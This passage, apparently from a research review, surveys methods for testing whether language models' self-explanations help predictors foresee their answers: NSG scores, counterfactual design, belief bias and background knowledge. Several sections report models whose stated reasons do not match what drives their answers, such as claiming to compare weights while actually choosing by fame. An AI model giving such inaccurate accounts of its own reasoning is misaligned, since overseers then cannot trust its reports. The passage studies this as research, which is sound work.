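Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven public datasets. Most of the datasets describe a person and ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. One consists of dilemmas for a self-driving car. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, each made up of a question and a counterfactual. The 18 models to be explained came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models made the predictions, and four of those were also among the 18.

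Every model's explanations helped on average, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Beyond the smallest models, size made no consistent difference. NSG varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% across models on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In one dilemma, driving straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their definition doesn't require that the predictors did better without them, so some may only have failed to help.

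Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 91.0% and 34.9%.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation could help a predictor without describing the model, for example by pointing out which symptoms matter in heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

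| Family | With the model's own explanations | With other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors predicted these answers correctly when given each model's own explanation and incorrectly when given the other's.

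But borrowed explanations still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of a respectable NSG can come from information that isn't specific to the model. The explanations could nonetheless be true, because two models that weigh symptoms the same way can truthfully give the same reasons.

Hong and Roth found something similar in their comparison of explanation types, where the predictor guessed a model's answers to other questions about the same passage. Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the answers of two other models. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly guessed that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.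 The same observation would help predict any model that answers carefully from the passage.

### Which questions to ask

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each explanation and write related questions. This takes little effort, and the questions tend to be relevant to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues object that unconstrained edits by language models are often irrelevant or unrealistic. Their counterfactuals are real records from the same dataset that differ from the original in at most two features. Because two features can change at once, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain, the test also covers reasons that depend on a combination of features.

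Real neighbours also have drawbacks. They require a dataset with many similar records, and the score depends on how different a neighbour is allowed to be. Qwen 3 32B's NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let more features differ. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis is less relevant to a very different patient, so predicting the answer depends more on what the model knows about the world.

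A third approach is to make controlled changes to the wording. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, based their changes on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern how informative, truthful, relevant and clear a speaker should be.

| Change | Original question | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? |
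| Replace a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Change a quantity word | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet? | This animal is a large wild tiger. Is it a good pet? |

They compared these questions with ones written by three language models, using the same explanations and two predictors. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one. The most revealing questions also depended on the predictor. Replacing a key term gave the weaker predictor its largest gain in four of six settings, while changing a quantity word was among the best choices for the stronger one. Adding context produced little gain for the stronger predictor, which was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

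Hong and Roth regard questions that produce larger gains as a more informative test. That is reasonable when the other questions are so easy that no explanation could help. But an evaluator who picks the set with the largest gain will overstate how useful the explanations are, so it is safer to choose questions based on the intended use before seeing any scores.

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that would let a predictor foresee the models' answers to counterfactual questions, and they used two very different sets of questions. In one setting, the prompt contained a hint, and the predictor had to say what the model would have answered without it. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only the related questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the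 predictor would need the reasoning.

Training raised scores by about 35 points on hints and about 2 points on related questions. The two figures have different units. For related questions the score is plain accuracy. For hints it is the *G-mean*, which combines the share of influential hints that the predictor detects (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of harmless hints that it correctly dismisses (the true negative rate, TNR):

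$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}}$$

So we can't conclude that training worked 17 times better on hints, though the contrast is still large. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the share of influential hints that the predictor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On related questions, the reasoning became more informative in only two of the four main datasets. There, the advantage of seeing the reasoning over seeing only the model's answer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. In the other two, predictions improved because the models' answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning, as Hase and Potts found by also running a predictor that never saw it. They found no improvement on related questions from MMLU.

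Training on one kind of question also did not help with the other. Even among hints, training helped mainly with those that recommended an answer. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on these hints, but only from 53% to 57% on hints that warned against an answer.

### Predictors that answer the question themselves

If a model is usually right, someone asked to predict its answer can just answer the question themselves, which is easier and usually gives the same result. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that language models used as predictors take this shortcut. The models to be explained were text classifiers, with tasks such as sorting biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The predictor first received a description of the task and, in most conditions, some texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations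 of those outputs. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, which came without explanations.

The classifier had misclassified half of the new texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Predictors that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they had to reproduce at least 40% of its errors to reach 70%. Apparently, the same texts were difficult for both the predictors and the classifier.

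Predictions mostly stayed the same whether the predictor had seen important words, free-text reasons, descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts, or no explanation. For a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", and another gave "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate a model generally made its predictions worse.

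These results could mean that the predictor ignores explanations, but they could also mean that the explanations contain nothing new. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. They saw the clearest gains on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the shortcut works less well. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

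Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops the predictor from classifying the texts itself, but an explanation can undo this by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation that gave only the name behind each label, for instance that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It outscored every genuine method of describing concepts.

An explanation can also correct a predictor's bias by accident. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, predictors without explanations expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model gave the same answer to the counterfactual as to the original question, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this improvement in the explanations' favour, but any text that argued for the original answer might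 have had the same effect.

In Hong and Roth's experiments with reworded questions, the explanations mostly had the opposite effect, making predictors less likely to repeat the model's original answer. The reduction was largest, up to 30 percentage points, when that answer was wrong. An explanation that always pushed predictors towards the original answer would therefore look good in one experiment and bad in the other.

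### People who expect the right answer

Human predictors take a similar shortcut. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue that people can predict a good model's answers by answering the questions themselves, so *belief bias* can distort tests of explanations. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a claim by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by the evidence for it.

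The researchers asked 123 people to predict which words each of two models would pick from a passage to answer a question, and collected 4,300 predictions. One model answered most questions correctly. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared, so it was nearly always wrong. After each prediction, participants saw what the model had picked.

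Without explanations, participants matched the weak model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. They kept answering the question themselves even after repeated evidence that the model did something else. Highlighting the ten words that had most influenced the model helped a lot, but which method of choosing those words worked better depended on the model.

| Way of choosing the highlighted words | Strong model predicted correctly | Weak model predicted correctly |
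|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients, a refinement of gradients | 84% | 58% |

An evaluator who tested only the strong model would have preferred integrated gradients. González and colleagues present this reversal as the main reason to include weak models. But the reversal disappears when each participant's first 15 predictions are included, which the researchers treated as practice and left out of the table. Plain gradients are then ahead for both models (82% against 71% for the strong one, and 64% against 34% for the weak one). Participants preferred the true answer to the weak model's answer with or without those predictions.

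Explanations may also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to 350 counterfactual questions. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

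The model predictors gained far more from explanations than these people did. On the questions both answered, the model predictor's yes or no matched people's only about 60% of the time. This is much weaker support for replacing people with models than Chen and colleagues found, but the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged what an explanation entails, while Hong and Roth's participants had to guess every time. Tests of explanations meant for people should include some human predictors.

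### Four checks on the predictor

In the baseline condition, the predictor should see the original question and answer but not the explanation. The evaluator should report accuracy with and without the explanation, as well as the gain. A gain of zero can mean that the explanation was useless, that it matched what the predictor already expected, or that the predictor ignored it.

**Shuffled explanations.** The evaluator gives the predictor an explanation of a different question to which the model gave the same answer. If accuracy still rises, the predictor is responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The evaluator then uses another model's explanation of the *same* question to separate general help with the task from information about this model. The invented results below show how to read the two checks together.

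| What the predictor sees besides the question and answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| The model's explanation of a different question | 72% |
| Another model's explanation of this question | 78% |
| The model's own explanation of this question | 80% |

The NSG is 10/30, or 33%. Of the 10 points gained, 2 would have come from almost any explanation, and only the last 2 depend on which model wrote the explanation. If the predictor could recover hidden labels from the explanation, as in Poché and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator should also add an explanation that only reveals those labels.

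The measured gain from explanations depends on the predictor. Among Mayne and colleagues' five predictors, the weakest, Qwen3-32B, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, while the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The gains still differ after normalising with the NSG formula, which gives 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the five predictors largely agreed on which models had the better explanations, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.75 out of 1. Rankings are therefore safer to report than a single figure, and the evaluator should show the results for each predictor separately.

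Poché and colleagues recommend including extra questions that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always predicts the correct answer scores 90% without knowing anything about the model. On yes-or-no questions where the model is right half the time, the same strategy scores 50%.

This last check uses the model's responses to choose the comparisons, which Shanklin and colleagues rule out in their definition of a faithfulness score. As a result, the score no longer describes typical use, and two models that make different mistakes get different tests. A sensible compromise is to draw the questions without looking at the model's answers, then report the gain separately for correct and incorrect answers.

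### One score for every kind of explanation

Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types is the most direct attempt to score them all the same way. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Short reasons that the model gave after its answer added 3 to 4 points, far less than step-by-step reasoning did, and single important words added almost nothing. When a language model turned the highlighted evidence into a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. These results can help someone decide what to show users of a question-answering system.

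The ranking doesn't hold in other settings. When Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' short explanations with their reasoning, the short explanations had the higher NSG, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. A long chain of reasoning about a passage often includes facts that answer other questions about it. But for a patient record, the predictor mainly needs to know which features affected the model's answer, and a short explanation gives these directly.

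Changing the method can also change the ranking. Hong and Roth trained small "student" models to imitate the explained models, with and without explanations in the training material, and measured how much the explanations improved the imitation. The results tended to agree with the predictor's for step-by-step reasoning, but the correlation was weak or even negative for highlighted words and sentences. With three models and two accuracy measures, each correlation rests on very few results, so they show at most that the two methods can disagree.

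Even with a perfect predictor, an explanation's score would depend on how well the questions suit its form. "I would have answered no to 'Do sparrows swim?'" lets a reader predict that one answer exactly but helps little with other animals, so it scores well if the evaluator asks about sparrows and near zero if the questions are about fish. "All aquatic animals swim" gets the opposite scores, though both explanations could be true of the same model.

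Evaluators can therefore use simulatability to compare different kinds of explanation by how much each helps a given predictor with a given set of questions. This is the right comparison when they know who will read the explanations and what those readers need to predict. They can't use it to rank explanations by how true they are, because a true explanation scores zero if it is irrelevant to the questions or if the predictor already expected the answers.

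## Explanations that depend on background knowledge

A true explanation can fail a prediction test because the predictor and the model disagree about the facts. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" leads a reader to predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model answers no, it may not follow the rule. But as Chen and colleagues point out, it may also follow the rule and not class pigs as omnivores.

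*Background knowledge* means the facts that a model holds and uses but that neither its input nor its explanation states. Let $E$ be the explanation, $B$ the evaluator's assumptions about the model's background knowledge, and $P$ the predicted answer. The prediction follows only from $E$ and $B$ together, so a wrong prediction refutes only the combination:

$$(E \land B) \Rightarrow P, \quad\text{so}\quad \neg P \Rightarrow (\neg E \lor \neg B)$$

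A correct prediction is ambiguous too. A model that believes pigs are herbivores, and that herbivores can use chopsticks, would also answer yes.

### The Duhem-Quine thesis

Philosophers of science know this problem as the Duhem-Quine thesis. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, they again looked for another planet, but this time the theory was wrong. The logician Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough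 of their other beliefs.

An evaluator can protect an explanation in the same way. If the model answers no about pigs and then about raccoons, the evaluator can suggest that it doesn't believe either animal is an omnivore. By attributing enough odd beliefs to the model, the evaluator can make the rule about omnivores fit any set of answers.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because an evaluator can ask the model whether pigs are omnivores, in a fresh conversation and as often as necessary. The answer is another output from the same model, so the evaluator still has to assume that the model uses the same fact when the question is about chopsticks. But this is a much smaller assumption than a guess about what the model believes. Recording the beliefs before running the test also helps, because the evaluator then can't choose them to make the explanation pass.

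### The hummingbird and the pea

Chen and colleagues used worked examples to show language models how to write counterfactuals. In one, a model has to say whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. It answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The predicted answer is yes, because a bill also weighs about 1 gram.

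Mayne and colleagues object that this prediction depends on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the model puts the bill at half a gram, then comparing weights should lead it to answer no. The evaluator would count that answer as a failure, even though the explanation was true.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose a test asks a model which object is heavier in each of 100 new pairs. The model compares the weights it remembers, which put 80 of the pairs in the right order. A predictor who reads "I compared the weights" and looks up the true weights will predict 80 of the model's answers correctly. The explanation is true, and the predictor's 20 errors come from the model's mistakes about weights.

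Suppose another model gives the same explanation but actually chooses the better-known object. Suppose too that choosing this way also gives the right answer for 80 pairs, that the weights the model states when asked also order 80 pairs correctly, and that the two sets of mistakes are independent.

| What the model really does | Predicted correctly from the true weights | Predicted correctly from the weights the model states |
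|---|---|---|
| Compares the weights it remembers | 80% | 100% |
| Picks the better-known object | 80% | 68% |

The 68% consists of the 64 pairs where the model's answer and its stated weights are both right, and the 4 where they are both wrong. The test distinguishes the true explanation from the false one when it uses the models' own weights, but with the true weights it only measures how often each model is right.

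Normalized Simulatability Gain wouldn't show this difference. A predictor who knows the true weights can guess without an explanation that a model will name the heavier object, so the gain is zero for both models. If the predictor has the first model's stated weights instead, it may well compare them without an explanation and score 100%, in which case an explanation can't raise its score. A better test for explanations like this one is how often the stated rule, applied to the model's own beliefs, gives the model's actual answer, compared with how often rival rules such as "pick the better-known object" do.

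### Models that ignore the numbers they know

Some real models behave like the second model in the table. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to make comparisons on ten attributes, such as the lengths of rivers and the populations of cities. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the numbers themselves. The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numbers, and they would have been right more often if they had followed those numbers.

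Three other things influenced the choices: which item came first in the question, which was more popular, and which had a name that tends to occur near words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers. For larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers became more predictive. So "I compared the lengths" can be a fair account of a large model's choice but a poor account of a small model's, even if both give the same answer about the Danube and the Rhine.

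An explanation can also become true during training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked models throughout training. The models at first tended to pick the item mentioned more often in their training text, then the item in a certain position in the question, and finally the item with the larger value. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model that relies on mention counts picks France, which appeared about three times as often. The phases came in the same order in small models and in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, though not every task and model size showed all three.

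Chan and colleagues detected the last phase by checking the models' choices against the true values, which suits their aim of finding out when models learn the task. But under this test, a model that carefully compared mistaken areas would partly look as if it weren't comparing areas. Lehmann and colleagues avoid this problem by checking choices against the models' own numbers.

### News summaries and medical advice

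Comparisons are easy to score because they have only two possible answers. Limpijankit and colleagues extended prediction tests to longer outputs, where no reader could predict the exact wording. An explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" still narrows down the possible summaries, and their method checks whether the model's output is one of them.

1. The model produces an output and an explanation, in either order.
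2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into small units of information, and writes new inputs to which the explanation should apply.
3. An annotator checks that each new input contains everything the explanation depends on, and discards it if anything is missing.
4. The model responds to the remaining inputs, and the annotator counts how many of the units appear in each response.

Precision is now a share of units instead of a share of correct guesses. For an explanation $e$, a new input $x'$ and the model's response $M(x')$,

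$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{a \in e : a \in M(x')\}|}{|\{a \in e\}|}$$

They chose two tasks they expected to differ. Summarising a news article is *skill-based*, because the article contains the facts and the model only has to select from them. Giving medical advice is *knowledge-based*, because the model has to add facts it learned in training. The medical questions came from a Taiwanese health website.

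In the news task, the annotator looks for the same units, such as "key event and its timing", in both the article and the summary. Medical explanations mix patient details with suggestions, so GPT-4 Turbo separates the two. The patient details decide whether a new question qualifies, and the suggestions count towards precision. In one example, the patient had had a runny nose and sneezing for over three months, and the explanation recommended an endoscopy or scan, a bacterial culture and a saline nasal washer. For a new patient with the same symptoms, the model suggested an antihistamine and a saline spray. The spray counted as a match for the washer, but the explanation's other two suggestions were missing from the model's answer, so the precision was 1/3.

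For each task, three students annotated 15 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, with three new inputs per explanation. The students didn't need medical training. GPT-4 Turbo then annotated explanations from three other models, 50 per setting with five new inputs each. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the students averaged 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medicine, compared with 0.54 and 0.74 among the students.

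| Model (annotator) | News, explanation first | News, explanation last | Medicine, explanation first | Medicine, explanation last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (students) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The news explanations also applied to more varied inputs. In the automatic evaluation, their generality was 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.19 to 0.21 for the medical explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models may be better at describing their behaviour on skill-based tasks, and that this kind of test suits those tasks better. They add that results may differ for other tasks of either type.

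### Skill against knowledge, or vague against specific

Limpijankit and colleagues also gave the models different instructions for each task. For the news task, they told models to mention only abstract themes and threatened a heavy penalty for any detail of the article. For the medical task, they asked for an account of the patient's situation with several next steps. They did this to bring out the contrast between the tasks, but the gap in generality may therefore come partly from the instructions.

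Asking for abstract themes may have raised precision for news too. Almost any summary of a news article mentions the key event, whichever model wrote it and whatever its explanation was. "Test for an infection with a bacterial culture" is much easier to leave out. Nobody measured how well readers could have predicted the units without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to Claude's 0.93.

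Limpijankit and colleagues ran one check on their scoring, in which the model could see its original explanation while responding to the new input. Precision rose to 1.00. They infer that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour and not from the set-up. The check shows that a perfect score was possible, but comparing the tasks also requires knowing what an irrelevant explanation would have scored, which the check doesn't show.

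The set-up also failed more often in medicine. The students judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, when the explanation had offered it as a cause. Of the 76 new articles, 74 contained everything the explanation required, compared with only 52 of the 90 new medical questions.

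Even the questions that passed the filter could be unfair tests of an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine a user who sometimes has chest pain during exercise, and whom a model advises to warm up and take it easier. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it. The second question would pass the filter because it contains every detail of the first, and the filter doesn't check whether any new details matter. The advice changes because of the model's background knowledge about caffeine, which wasn't relevant to the first explanation.

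The gap also shrinks from 0.45 to 0.18 for Claude, and disappears for Llama, when the explanation comes after the output. It's not obvious why the order should matter so much if reliance on knowledge were the main cause.

Chen and colleagues' earlier results show the same tendency. Precision averaged 89.0% when models picked the more helpful of two replies to an online post and 79.8% on factual questions, although the models were less accurate at picking replies than at answering the questions. That comparison has no baseline either, and GPT-4 made the predictions for the replies while people made them for the factual questions.

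So these medical explanations were less useful for predicting the models' outputs, but the data don't show that background knowledge was the reason. A fairer experiment would ask for both abstract and specific explanations in each task, and use predictions made without an explanation as a baseline.

### Supplying the missing facts

An evaluator who doesn't know what the model believes can ask it. This needn't take long for beliefs about the weights of objects, since 20 objects make 190 pairs but need only 20 questions. It is harder to do for free-text reasons, because the evaluator first has to work out which beliefs matter. Chen and colleagues consider finding out the model's beliefs too slow and difficult to do for every counterfactual, so they tell predictors to accept whatever the explanation states and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge.

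That can mix a model's false claims with accurate human knowledge. In one of their examples, a model gives an elephant's weight as about 1 pound. The predictor accepts this, adds that tigers weigh 300 to 500 pounds, and predicts that the model will answer that an elephant can't defeat a tiger. But a model that is so wrong about elephants could give almost any answer about tigers. Human knowledge is still the right choice for testing how well readers will predict the model, because readers will fill the gaps in the same way, but it is wrong for testing whether the explanation is true.

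A model may not use the beliefs it reports. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that models can't report confidence levels that obey the basic axioms of probability. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that a single report isn't enough to attribute a belief to a model, and that the belief should also be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each number in three wordings and kept the one in which the model was most confident, but that doesn't show that the model uses the number. When a model's answers contradict its stated weights, either the explanation is false or the model stated the wrong weights.

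Inferring the model's beliefs about the objects' weights from its answers would be a mistake. Any consistent ranking of a finite set of objects fits some set of weights, even if the model ranked them by fame. The explanation "I compared the weights" could then fail only if the answers were inconsistent, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Another remedy is to put the facts in the prompt, for example, "A pea weighs 1 gram and a dollar bill weighs 1 gram. Could the pea balance the bill?" The evaluator no longer has to guess, and using made-up objects would avoid conflicts with what the model already believes. But the prompt also makes comparing weights the easiest approach. Lehmann and colleagues found that models of every size relied more on their numbers when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and numbers in the prompt could well have a similar effect. A correct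 answer would therefore show that the model can follow the rule, but not that it did so when the numbers were absent.

The evaluator can also stay close to the original input. "Could a bee hummingbird balance a scale with two peas on it?" can be answered without a further assumption, because the explanation already gives both weights. Mayne and colleagues limit their counterfactuals to two changed features partly for this reason. However, the test then covers very little of what the explanation implies. It also doesn't always remove the problem, since a prediction about a patient who differs only in age still depends on the model's assumptions about age and heart disease. Because tiny changes of wording can alter a model's output, Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to measure that sensitivity separately. Evaluators could do this by rewording the original question without changing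 its meaning and counting how often the answer changes.

Some predictions can be tested without knowing the facts or what the model believes about them. If a model compares the lengths of two rivers, it should name the same river when the question lists them in the opposite order. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured, which is strong evidence against "I compared the values" as a full account of its answers. A model that picks the more famous river would also pass this check, so passing is weaker evidence for the explanation than failing is against it.

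### Letting the model write the alternatives

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, let the model itself decide which other inputs fit its explanation. They generalise sufficiency, which earlier tests apply to lists of words. A list is sufficient if other inputs with the same words get the same output. A free-text explanation is sufficient if other inputs that could have the same explanation get the same output. In symbols, the condition for an input $x$ with explanation $e$ is

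$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x')\,p(x' \mid e)\,dx'$$

The left side is the probability of each output $y$ on the original input. The right side is the average probability of that output over other inputs $x'$, weighted by how likely each input is given the explanation.

For a word list, an evaluator can find other inputs that share the explanation by keeping the listed words and varying the rest. For a free-text reason, someone has to choose the distribution $p(x' \mid e)$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if inputs that share an explanation can get different outputs, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution and insufficient under another. Suppose a model answers yes about fish and no about starfish, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The explanation is sufficient if the other questions are all about fish, because the outputs match, but not if half of them are about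 starfish.

Their metric, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), takes the distribution from the model:

1. The model responds to the original input and explains its output.
2. In response to another prompt, the model uses the explanation to write alternative inputs.
3. The model responds to each alternative, under the same instructions as for the original.
4. The evaluator compares the distribution of the new outputs with that of the original output.

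For the hummingbird, the explanation might be "the first object weighs more than the second". If the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight is half a gram, it may write "Could a pea balance a scale with a dollar bill on it?" as an alternative question. A predictor using the objects' true weights would judge that the explanation doesn't apply to this question, but it does apply under the model's estimates. If the model then answers no, as it did for the hummingbird, the answer supports the explanation, and the evaluator doesn't need to find out what the model's estimate was.

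Nguyen and colleagues found the explanations generally insufficient, even though the model picks its own test cases, which ought to favour the explanations. Scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and output uncertainty. The scores agreed with the results of targeted changes to the input where both kinds of test applied, and the researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's activations. This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations help predictors, because an explanation can make an answer easier to guess without containing enough to determine it.

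This method gives the evaluator less control because the model writes the alternatives. The model could write near copies of the original, which would easily get the same output. It could also write alternatives that don't fit its explanation, and the low score would reflect poor writing. An explanation that repeats the answer might do very well, because the model could write other questions with that answer. The evaluator should therefore remove the answer from the explanation first. The alternatives may also differ from the questions that users ask. Checking a sample by hand would catch the worst of these problems, though judging whether an alternative fits the explanation can again depend on what the model believes.

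### Explanations that predict nothing

The explanation "I compared the weights" is hard to test because its predictions depend on the model's beliefs, which the evaluator can't see. Knowing those beliefs wouldn't help test "I know this from general knowledge", because that explanation is consistent with either a yes or a no about the dollar bill, whatever the model believes the bill weighs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns systems that describe a network's activity in words, requires that a check be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that give the same result even after researchers randomise the model's weights, which means they can't be explaining anything about the model. Evaluators can run a similar check on a written explanation by attaching it to the opposite answer. "I know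 from general knowledge that a pea can't balance a dollar bill" sounds as natural as the same sentence with "can", whereas "a pea and a bill both weigh 1 gram, so they wouldn't balance" is absurd.

An explanation can also look specific and still predict nothing new. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answers that citrus can grow in Ulaanbaatar and explains only that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar. According to their instructions, nobody can guess the model's answer to the follow-up question about palm trees from this explanation. On factual questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote counterfactuals to suit the explanations, but only 53% to 59% of these counterfactuals led to a prediction.

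Precision counts only the questions where an explanation led to a prediction, so an explanation that never leads to one gets no score instead of a bad one. Evaluators should therefore report how often an explanation led to a prediction as well as how often those predictions were right.

How much "I know this from general knowledge" implies depends on the context. If the prompt includes a passage about hummingbirds, the explanation implies that the model would give the same answer without the passage. If a user has suggested an answer, it implies that the suggestion made no difference. The evaluator can test either claim by deleting the passage or suggestion and checking whether the answer changes. When the prompt contains nothing to delete, the evaluator's best option is to ask the model which facts it used. A reply such as "A pea weighs about 1 gram" may be false, and the model may not have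 used that fact, but the reply leads to predictions that the evaluator can test.

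## Explanations that cite the model's own bias or default

Suppose a model answers yes to "Do dolphins swim?" and explains, "I usually answer yes to short questions about animals." This explanation doesn't name any part of the prompt as the cause, so an evaluator has no specific part to delete or edit. Asking "Do starfish swim?" can't show whether the explanation is correct, because a yes would also fit the rule "all aquatic animals swim" and a no could be an exception to the habit.

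Running the original question 100 times doesn't test the explanation either. It measures how reliably the model answers yes about dolphins, but the explanation is a property claim about many inputs. The evaluator needs to measure the rate of the behaviour on many prompts of the kind the explanation describes and on a *comparison class* of other prompts. The invented rates below are for short questions with known answers.

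| Correct answer | Model answers yes about animals | Model answers yes about plants |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 98% | 97% |
| No | 70% | 15% |

The first row is nearly useless, because a model that answered accurately would produce it too. The second row supports the explanation, since the model wrongly answers yes far more often about animals than about plants. If the rate for plants were also 70%, the model would still have a habit of answering yes, but it wouldn't be specific to animals.

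The number of prompts matters more than the number of responses. Thirty responses to each of ten prompts make 300 responses, but a few unusual prompts could still produce the whole difference.

### Sine waves in MATLAB

In one real case, a model plotted a sine wave in MATLAB instead of the user's data. Karvonen and colleagues, whose automated pipeline found the case, attributed it to a strong default, because sine waves also appeared with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

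Before accepting the explanation, an evaluator can write down which results would have counted against it.

| Possible result | What it would have meant |
|---|---|
| Other MATLAB prompts rarely lead to sine waves. | Something else in the original prompt was responsible. |
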